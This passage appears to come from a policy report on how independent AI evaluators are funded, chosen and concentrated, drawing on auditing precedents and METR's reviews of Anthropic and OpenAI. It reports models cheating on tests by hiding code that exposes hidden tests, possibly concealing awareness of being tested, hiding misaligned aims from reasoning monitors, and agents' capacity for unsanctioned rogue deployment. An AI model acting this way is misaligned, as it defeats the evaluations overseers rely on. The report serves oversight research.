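The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped. But the payments began for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if a fund paid the fee, and without repeat measurements an auditor could collect the higher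 fee without doing the work. The results therefore support the whole package but provide little evidence about a central fund on its own.

The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, so there may be much less dishonesty to remove. Repeat checks are also easier for pollution, because two laboratories using the same procedure should get similar results from the same chimney. In AI, two honest teams could reach very different results for the same model by counting cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Paying evaluators to match a second team would reward them for guessing its method. The factories also cleaned up because they feared a regulator that could close them, while AI developers mostly decide what to do with a bad report.

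### Random assignment in Italy

In 2011 Italy adopted a reform that fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, though Duflo and colleagues knew of no such reform. Mayors had chosen the professional auditors who reviewed their municipalities' accounts, and the new law replaced that choice with a lottery. The lottery reached each municipality only when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could measure its effect by comparing municipalities that switched early with those still waiting.

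Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57% served a second term. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. These financial results are less direct evidence of honest auditing than Gujarat's repeat measurements. But the reform mostly changed who chose the auditor and whether the auditor could be kept on, so it is better evidence that the power to choose the auditor matters in itself.

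The effects were stronger where the mayor's last appointee had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. This evidence is only suggestive, but it bears directly on AI evaluators hired for short pilots. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### Enron and the limits on consulting

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, conclude that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. The consulting and other work roughly doubled the fees Andersen stood to lose, but the audit fee alone would have been a strong reason to keep Enron happy. A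 single case cannot show how much each payment mattered.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audited. The act also moved the hiring of auditors from executives to a committee of independent directors and created a nonprofit board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea.

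Researchers have disagreed about how much harm the consulting fees did. In 2002 the accounting scholars Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit work. That year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and reputational damage more than losing fees. Koivula and Tlaie overstate the evidence when they write that studies of financial auditing show a systematic bias towards management.

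Studies of this kind are also weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because they compare companies that chose their own auditors and services. A company with complicated accounts may need more consulting and also be more likely to report doubtful earnings. The more reassuring results offer only limited comfort about AI evaluation, because investors can sue a financial auditor after a collapse, while someone harmed by an AI model would usually find it much harder to hold an evaluator responsible.

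### Five ways to pay for AI evaluation

The arrangements for funding AI evaluation differ in who chooses the evaluator as well as in where the money comes from.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | To please the developer and win the next contract |
| Donations to the evaluator | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | To keep the developer's permission to work there, and to keep donors |
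| A common fund that developers pay into voluntarily | The fund's administrator | To please an administrator who needs the developers to keep paying |
| A levy set by law | A body named in the law | To please that body, whose rules developers may lobby to change |
| The government's general budget | A government agency | To please officials, who may have political reasons to prefer one result |

Accenture's work for Anthropic is the clearest example of payment by the developer. A fixed fee prevents the developer from paying more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Gujarat's old system shows how badly this arrangement can work, even when an auditor can lose its licence for lying.

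METR relies on donations, so Anthropic cannot cut its budget. But Anthropic can still decide whether to give METR access, and Reuters reports that experts see Anthropic's and OpenAI's power to choose their reviewers as a threat to independence. Donors also tend to favour evaluators they already know.

A voluntary common fund can take the choice of evaluator away from the individual developer. But developers can stop contributing if they dislike the fund's choices, and an administrator who expects this may avoid evaluators known to be harsh. The fund also cannot give an evaluator access unless the developers have agreed in advance to admit anyone it sends.

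With a levy, developers have to keep paying whether or not they like the results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds the board that oversees American auditors this way, by making public companies pay it an annual fee. The fee covers oversight of audits, not the audits themselves. An AI levy could fund both evaluations and their oversight, but a legislature would have to agree on who pays, how much, and who appoints the people running it. The same law could require developers to give evaluators access.

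State-funded evaluators face the least commercial pressure but the most political pressure. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had no basis in legislation as of May 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That spring, the former Anthropic researcher chosen as its director was forced out within days of starting. An evaluator that depends on such an agency for funding could lose that funding when the politics change.

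Government funding does not guarantee that results will be published. A June 2026 executive order asked American developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Confidentiality may be justified for tests of weapons capabilities, but it prevents readers from judging whether an evaluation was thorough.

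### Koivula and Tlaie's common fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an "AI Assessment Fund" in Tech Policy Press. Frontier developers would pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05%. They put annual capital spending at the leading companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The payment would rise automatically as companies built more.

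The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Assessors would have to show experience and good information security, and use approved methods that could change with the technology. Any assessor working with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

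In the longer term, Koivula and Tlaie want formal accreditation of assessors, insurance discounts for developers that undergo credible assessments, and liability laws that make developers pay for harm. They accept that insurance would be difficult to arrange, because AI risks could be global and affect many insured parties at once.

The proposal's main strength is that it covers both who pays the evaluator and who chooses it. It leaves out Gujarat's random assignment and repeat checks, so much would depend on the nonprofit's judgement. Contributions are also based on capital spending, so a developer that rents its computing power would pay less than a rival of the same size that builds data centres. A percentage of total spending on computing would be fairer.

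Five companies paying the suggested amounts would raise $50 million to $250 million a year, which looks adequate but not generous for a field of this size. Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest single contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's estimate. If developers can spend that much on evaluators they choose themselves, a small common fund might only pay for a second opinion.

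### Anthropic's stated preference

Anthropic agrees with the principle, since it wants pooled or government funding for evaluation in the long term. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no settled system exists yet for funding independent evaluation. The company's June policy framework also recommended funding mechanisms that keep evaluators free of conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

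Anthropic's draft legislation is less ambitious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* describes a bill that the company showed to members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have to report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours of finishing an evaluation. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

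Registration and the duty to report would give evaluators some protection, since a developer could not legally ask them to keep quiet about the worst dangers. But even with a ban on payment for results, evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Anthropic may see the bill as a first step that Congress could accept, and nothing in it appears to rule out a common fund later. Still, the preference for pooled money would be more credible if the draft set a date for switching to it.

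### An illustration with round numbers

The Gujarat package could be adapted to AI roughly as follows, using hypothetical numbers. Five developers each pay $20 million a year into a fund and agree to admit any evaluator the fund sends. Ten teams qualify, and the fund needs 40 evaluations a year. The fund assigns each one to a team by lottery, pays $2 million whatever the result, and picks one in five at random for a full repeat by a different team.

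| Use of the money | Number | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluations | 40 | 80 |
| Repeat evaluations | 8 | 16 |
| Administration | | 4 |
| Total | | 100 |

A team carries out an average of four first evaluations a year. Suppose it shades all four in the developers' favour, and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated by a second team. The chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. After two years and eight evaluations, it is about 83%. If the second team notices the shading only half the time, the chance of discovery in the first year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

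Even 34% could be a strong deterrent, because a team expelled for dishonesty would lose its income from the fund, which averages $9.6 million a year per team, including repeats. A developer could not promise a team more evaluations in return for a favorable report, because the lottery decides who gets them. The developer could still offer the team consulting work or offer to buy it, so the fund would need to ban both.

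The fund should not treat every disagreement between two teams as misconduct. It could ask both teams to write down their scoring rules in advance, including how they count cheating, and investigate only the differences that those rules do not explain. This would make repeat checks fairer, but the rules could still be wrong, since two teams can follow the same bad method and agree.

### Where too few teams qualify

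Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the new system could use. AI evaluation is a much smaller field, and only a few organisations can do any one kind of evaluation.

Suppose that only three of the ten teams in the illustration can test for biological weapons risks, and one of them is ineligible because it has other business with the developer. The lottery then chooses between two teams, and the one not chosen does any repeat evaluation. Each team knows that the other would check its work and that it will probably check the other's work soon, so both have a reason to be lenient. If all ten teams were eligible, the first team would have only a one-in-nine chance of guessing its checker.

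Security clearances could further shrink the pool of evaluators. Tests related to nuclear weapons may require classified information, in which case only people cleared by a government can run them. The government would then largely decide who entered the lottery, even if developers or donors paid.

Repeating an evaluation also takes time. If a full evaluation takes 20 business days and the repeat starts afterwards, the developer either waits 40 business days or releases the model before the second result arrives. Running both at once avoids the delay but requires two qualified teams to be free in the same month. The first team would also find out about the repeat while still working, unless the fund kept the teams apart.

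Random assignment also wastes knowledge when evaluators need a long time to learn how a company works. An embedded team may spend weeks learning the internal tools and which employees to ask. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings. The abstract of another version of Vannutelli's paper reports larger effects for auditors with more expertise, which points to a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping people who know the subject.

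Longer assignments seem a reasonable compromise for embedded work. Italian auditors served three-year terms under the lottery, and the improvement in municipal finances appeared at once and stayed nearly constant throughout the term. An AI evaluator could serve a single term of two or three years, which would give it time to learn but no reason to seek reappointment.

Repeat checks could also be cheaper than a full second evaluation. A second team could rescore a random sample of saved transcripts or rerun a few tasks chosen after the first team submitted its report. This would catch selective scoring and some careless work, but it would miss weaknesses that the first team never tested for. For the most sensitive subjects, government institutes such as UK AISI could do the checking if they did not compete for the fund's contracts. Their role would be similar to that of the engineering colleges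 in Gujarat.

When only one or two teams are qualified, a lottery adds very little. The fund would do better to choose a team openly, publish its reasons and use some of the $16 million set aside for repeats to train new teams. Italy's reform attracted almost 14,000 new auditors, about 60% of the resulting pool, but it could draw on many existing accountants. The number of people who can test a frontier model for dangerous biological capabilities will grow much more slowly.

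## What are the risks of relying on one evaluator?

When very few teams can test for a particular risk, many developers and governments depend on the same people. METR is the clearest example. In 2026 it assessed four developers for a single report, became the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, and signed one of OpenAI's four agreements for embedded assessment.

### Who examines which developer

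The table lists the main engagements from 2025 and 2026 that evaluators or developers have made public. There may be others that nobody has announced.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Loss of control, incidents, speed of AI research, reviews of risk reports | Employee-like access for six staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; earlier, autonomous abilities and the Hugging Face incident | Embedded, limited to that run |
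| METR | Google, Meta | Risks from AI agents used inside the company | Internal models and non-public information, for one report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Scheming and covert subversion | Six staff embedded for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Embedded for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Embedded, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
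| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Embedded; access still unsettled in September 2026 |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Review of one chapter of a risk report |
| SecureBio | OpenAI | Biological capabilities | Four days of testing before release |
| FAR.AI | OpenAI | Safeguards against misuse | Attacks on the safeguards before release |
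| UK AISI and CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Biological misuse, cyberattacks, safeguards | Early models and direct contact with safety teams |

METR is the only evaluator here that has worked with four developers, but most of its work has been with OpenAI and Anthropic. All the model evaluations it lists as partnerships with a developer were of those two companies' models. Google and Meta appear in the table only because they took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, although AVERI has also audited Google DeepMind.

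Concentration varies by risk. For biological weapons, a reader can compare SecureBio's findings with those of two government institutes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and both institutes had tested its models before release. But these testers have different specialities, and a team of virologists could not take over METR's work on autonomous agents.

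METR also investigates accidents and advises public bodies. After its work on the Hugging Face incident, it began looking into the cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide. METR says it is a partner of UK AISI, gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and belongs to a cybersecurity task force in California. These bodies may therefore be unable to give a fully independent second opinion on METR's view of a developer, because their own views may come partly from METR.

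### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR carried out the assessment between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. Because METR was examining companies rather than a product about to launch, it could include models the public had never seen.

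METR then added its own evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges. To judge whether agents might attempt something harmful, METR's staff studied real incidents, including some the companies had reported privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It expected that to change within months.

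METR wrote the public report after the companies had approved the use of their non-public information. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They had no right to approve the text, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The finished report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

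The report is valuable mainly because no other outsider has produced anything comparable, but this is also its main weakness. METR chose the question, wrote most of the benchmarks, weighed the evidence and decided which redactions were important enough to mention. Each company could correct mistakes about itself, but no second team had seen the same material from all four companies and could judge whether METR had weighed it well. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 with the same framework, which makes it easier to see what has changed but also carries over any mistakes in the framework.

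### What it cost to depend on one measurement

METR's best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon, failed for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with estimates that ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The estimate of h is well supported only if the task suite contains enough tasks that the model fails.

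A hypothetical example shows how much the result can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose that β is 0.6 and that a model solves four out of ten tasks that would each take a person 24 hours. If the curve passes through that point, the time horizon is about 12 hours. Now suppose that the model cheated on three of the six tasks it failed, and that the testers count those three as successes. The model's score rises to seven out of ten, and a curve through that point gives a time horizon of about 99 hours.

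Before GPT-5.6 Sol arrived, METR had warned that its measurements were noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The suite had more than 100 tasks, and the longest took people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is far longer than any of those tasks.

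Cheating made the shortage of hard tasks worse. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. Throwing out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused some of the cheating.

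When METR's time horizon measurement failed for GPT-5.6, everyone who used it to follow AI progress lost that measurement at the same time. METR had to use other evidence to judge that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's report gave no view on that threshold, and the failed measurement could not confirm OpenAI's claim.

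A second evaluator, Apollo Research, used different tests to check GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. According to Transformer, Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have stopped saying when it recognised them. METR had seen the model reason a good deal about the test environment, and took some comfort from how openly it misbehaved, because such obvious misbehaviour is easy to catch. Apollo's result doesn't refute METR's interpretation, but it gives readers a reason to be less comfortable with it.

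METR has since changed its tests to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement, in a November update described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but scoring them depends more on METR's own staff, who decide what counts as useful, whereas anyone can rerun an automatic test of code.

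Some critics think that people relied too heavily on the original measure from the start. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because a consistent measure can reveal a trend even if its hours should not be taken literally, and by the spring of 2026 METR had found agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. But any error in the human times affects every model on the graph, so testing more models will not reveal it.

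### When two evaluators make the same mistake

How much a second evaluator helps depends on why evaluators miss faults. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause, such as a flawed test that both use. That cause makes both evaluators miss the fault 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each evaluator misses it with a probability of 1/9, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. The chance that both miss it is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%.

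| Evaluators | All miss the fault, independent errors | All miss the fault, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When evaluators' errors share a cause, a second evaluator still nearly halves the risk, but a third reduces it only a little more and a fifth hardly at all. After the second, the money would be better spent on a different method.

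Nobody knows the true rates, because evaluators rarely find out what they missed. One way to learn more is to plant a fault and see whether evaluators find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internals or training data, failed. If a developer gives all its evaluators the same limited access, they could all fail in the same way, however different they are otherwise.

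Biological evaluations show how organisations that look independent can share an error by using the same test. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were publicly described, and models had come close to the maximum score on two of them.

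One set of questions tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct procedure, so a good score may be weak evidence of danger. Ho and Berg rate SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test considerably higher because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. But it is still a written test and cannot show whether someone could do the work by hand. SecureBio is now fitting it into the EU's framework as well. If the test misses a danger, a developer and the AI Office could both miss it and take each other's results as confirmation.

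Shared software can also spread mistakes. METR has made Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, available to anyone, and its progress report mentions at least one government unit among the intended users. This saves small teams months of work, but a scoring bug in Hawk could affect every team that uses it.

### Not enough people

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview. It could not fill its vacancies despite offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that she would like the team to be many times larger and that the limit was people, not money. The figures fit her account, since paying all 35 staff the top salary would have cost about $17.6 million a year, a quarter of the $71 million that donors committed in the six months to August.

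METR's June progress report was more positive, describing strong interest from candidates and several good hires. Both accounts can be true if demand for METR's work is growing faster than METR is. 金融界 reports that governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help.

The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's August staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unread. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about volume is hard to dispute. An evaluator short of time will tend to stick to the tests it already knows, so a weakness those tests miss may stay hidden at every developer it works with.

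New laws could make the shortage worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Suppose such a rule covered six developers with one frontier model each, and every evaluation needed three specialist teams for 20 business days. The evaluations would take 6 developers × 3 evaluations × 3 teams × 20 days = 1,080 team-days a year. At 220 working days a year, that would occupy about five teams full-time. If each team had six people, 30 specialists would have no time to invent new tests, and the compliance audits would be additional work.

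Thirty may be feasible for a whole country, but the specialists would have to come from a small pool, and developers want to hire the same people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the work until enough private verifiers exist. That would allow more time, provided that the government could recruit people METR could not.

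### If the evaluator loses access, money or trust

A developer with one main evaluator has no quick replacement if the relationship ends. Anthropic said in October that it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, but a new team would need months to learn the company's systems. The public might learn nothing about internal risks in the meantime.

Losing METR would also affect several companies at once. If its donors withdrew, METR would have to cut back its work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and on any later edition of the *Frontier Risk Report*. A serious theft of data from METR could have the same effect faster, because every developer would have reason to suspend METR's access at the same time. METR's two security incidents in 2026 did not lead to such a suspension.

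A company can lose its clients' trust because it might leak their information, even if nobody shows that it has. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplied training data to several competing developers. TIME's *How Meta's $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* reports that OpenAI and Google soon began winding down their work with Scale, although OpenAI's finance chief had said that it would continue.

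Developers could leave Scale for its competitors, one of which said that demand had tripled overnight. But developers that lost confidence in METR would find few other evaluators with the same skills. They could also use suspected leaks as a respectable excuse for removing an evaluator they disliked.

### Barring evaluators from working at two developers

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a ban on working at two developers at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, it would force three of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* to find a new evaluator, and some of METR's staff might leave to found one. This would reduce concentration and might be healthy in the long run, but at first it would divide a scarce group of experts into smaller teams, each with less experience and fewer colleagues to check its work.

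A rule that protected secrets by limiting each evaluator to one developer would discourage criticism. METR can currently risk a dispute with OpenAI because it could continue its work at Anthropic. An evaluator limited to one developer would lose all its inside work if that developer ended the agreement. Rules for individuals, including a waiting period before anyone moves to a competitor, would protect most of the same secrets and discourage criticism less.

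### Pressure on METR, and METR's own influence

A sole evaluator attracts pressure from everyone who cares about the result. Developers want to avoid embarrassment, and politicians may want evidence for or against regulation. If several evaluators had published findings about the companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, the unflattering claims that METR left out might have appeared elsewhere.

METR also has power of its own. It decides which risks to examine first, and others may take its silence on a subject as reassurance. Its published proposals for how developers should assess the risk of losing control involve working with METR. This isn't improper, since METR knows the subject well, but an organisation that both proposes the standard and does the assessments is unlikely to discover that the standard is wrong.

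Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a broader concern in September 2026. He welcomed embedded evaluators but wrote that governance "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation from countries and fields, including academia, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026). NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* takes him to mean mainly the large AI companies, while AFP reports the remark as a warning about oversight. Microsoft builds its own models and has an interest in keeping competitors from writing the rules, but the warning is sensible on either reading. Adding more evaluators would not address it if Anthropic and OpenAI chose them all.

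### The case for concentration

Letting one organisation do much of the work makes results easier to compare, because it can apply the same method to every developer and to each new model over several years. If four evaluators each reported on a different company, a reader would struggle to tell whether one company was safer or had been given an easier test. METR gave up part of this advantage when it avoided obvious comparisons between companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but an evaluator with firmer publication rights would not have to.

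Evaluators also learn from each investigation. People who have investigated the Hugging Face incident will know better what to look for at Anthropic. Since so few people can do this work, one strong team may be better than four weak ones.

The security argument for using one evaluator is only partly right. Suppose there are four developers, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. The chance of any breach is 5% with one evaluator and 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, with four. But a breach at the single evaluator would expose all four developers, while if four evaluators each worked with one developer, a breach at one of them would expose only one. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.2 a year in both cases. Concentration reduces this number only if the single evaluator has better security, which it might be able to afford. If all four evaluators worked with all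 four developers, the expected number of exposures would rise to 0.8 a year, so second opinions do increase the security risk.

A well-known evaluator can also negotiate better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted a public report whose text they could not veto. A small firm looking for its first contract would probably not have secured those terms.

### Credit ratings and shopping for leniency

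Competition can make assessments worse when the company being assessed chooses the assessor. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market for decades, until Fitch became a serious competitor around 2000.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller share of the market. Where Fitch was stronger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. One explanation is that competition reduces the future profits from a good reputation, so an agency has less reason to protect its own. Another is that borrowers could now threaten to switch agencies.

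Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this finding. They argued that differences between industries explained both Fitch's market share and the higher ratings, and that the link disappeared once they accounted for those differences. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, a competitor paid by investors, began covering that company. Together, these studies suggest that competition is most likely to do harm when the companies being rated choose and pay all the competitors.

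AI developers are in the borrowers' position, since they decide which evaluators to admit. A developer looking for leniency can get it from honest evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the most favourable report. In the earlier example, each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a model's serious fault. If their errors are independent, a developer that hires two evaluators has a 1 − 0.8², or 36%, chance of getting a clean report to publish. With five evaluators, the chance is 67%. If the developer had to publish all five reports, the chance that none of them mentioned the fault would be 0.03%.

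There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has shopped for evaluators in this way, but it would be hard to detect because a developer does not have to announce an evaluation that it has the right to suppress. Investors can also eventually check ratings agencies' judgments against which borrowers default, whereas AI evaluators mostly face no comparable test.

Relying on METR alone does not fully prevent developers from shopping for an evaluator either. As long as evaluation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes METR's terms can skip outside evaluation of the risk METR would have assessed. Assigning evaluators by lottery would remove the developer's choice, but it requires several qualified teams. A simpler rule would require developers to disclose each evaluator they hire before the work starts and to explain why any report is not published.

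## Who reviews evaluation findings today?

Scientific review is cheaper than repeating an evaluation. Experts who did not do the work read the methods and evidence and judge whether these support the conclusions. Journals have long relied on such review, but in frontier AI it is only about a year old. Most of it covers what developers write about their own models.

METR produced a finding when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but it reviews a developer's findings when it reads the developer's risk report and judges whether the argument holds. A reviewer starts from the evidence the developer chose to present, so it can spot weak reasoning more easily than missing facts.

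### METR's pilot review in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. It chose METR to review the report, and METR began on 20 August, after both models had gone on sale.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and samples of data from alignment tests. It could also talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To catch misstatements, METR then asked to interview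 employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and let METR contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing.

The checklist led to the most useful correction. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide such signs if training penalises them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model would probably not have exposed this mistake, because the company was mistaken about its own training.

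An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining doubt was that Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned aims without writing down a plan to do so, in which case reading its reasoning would not help. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models. It said at the time that this kind of review would not hold up if a developer tried to game it.

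### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR next reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that was also already on sale. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

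METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

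METR also assessed the five redactions Anthropic had made in the public version, and thought that disclosing those passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, but METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. METR (2026) published a review of each version and recommends the first review to readers. This is good practice because the first review shows how well Anthropic argued before it received outside help.

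METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence.

### The section on automated research

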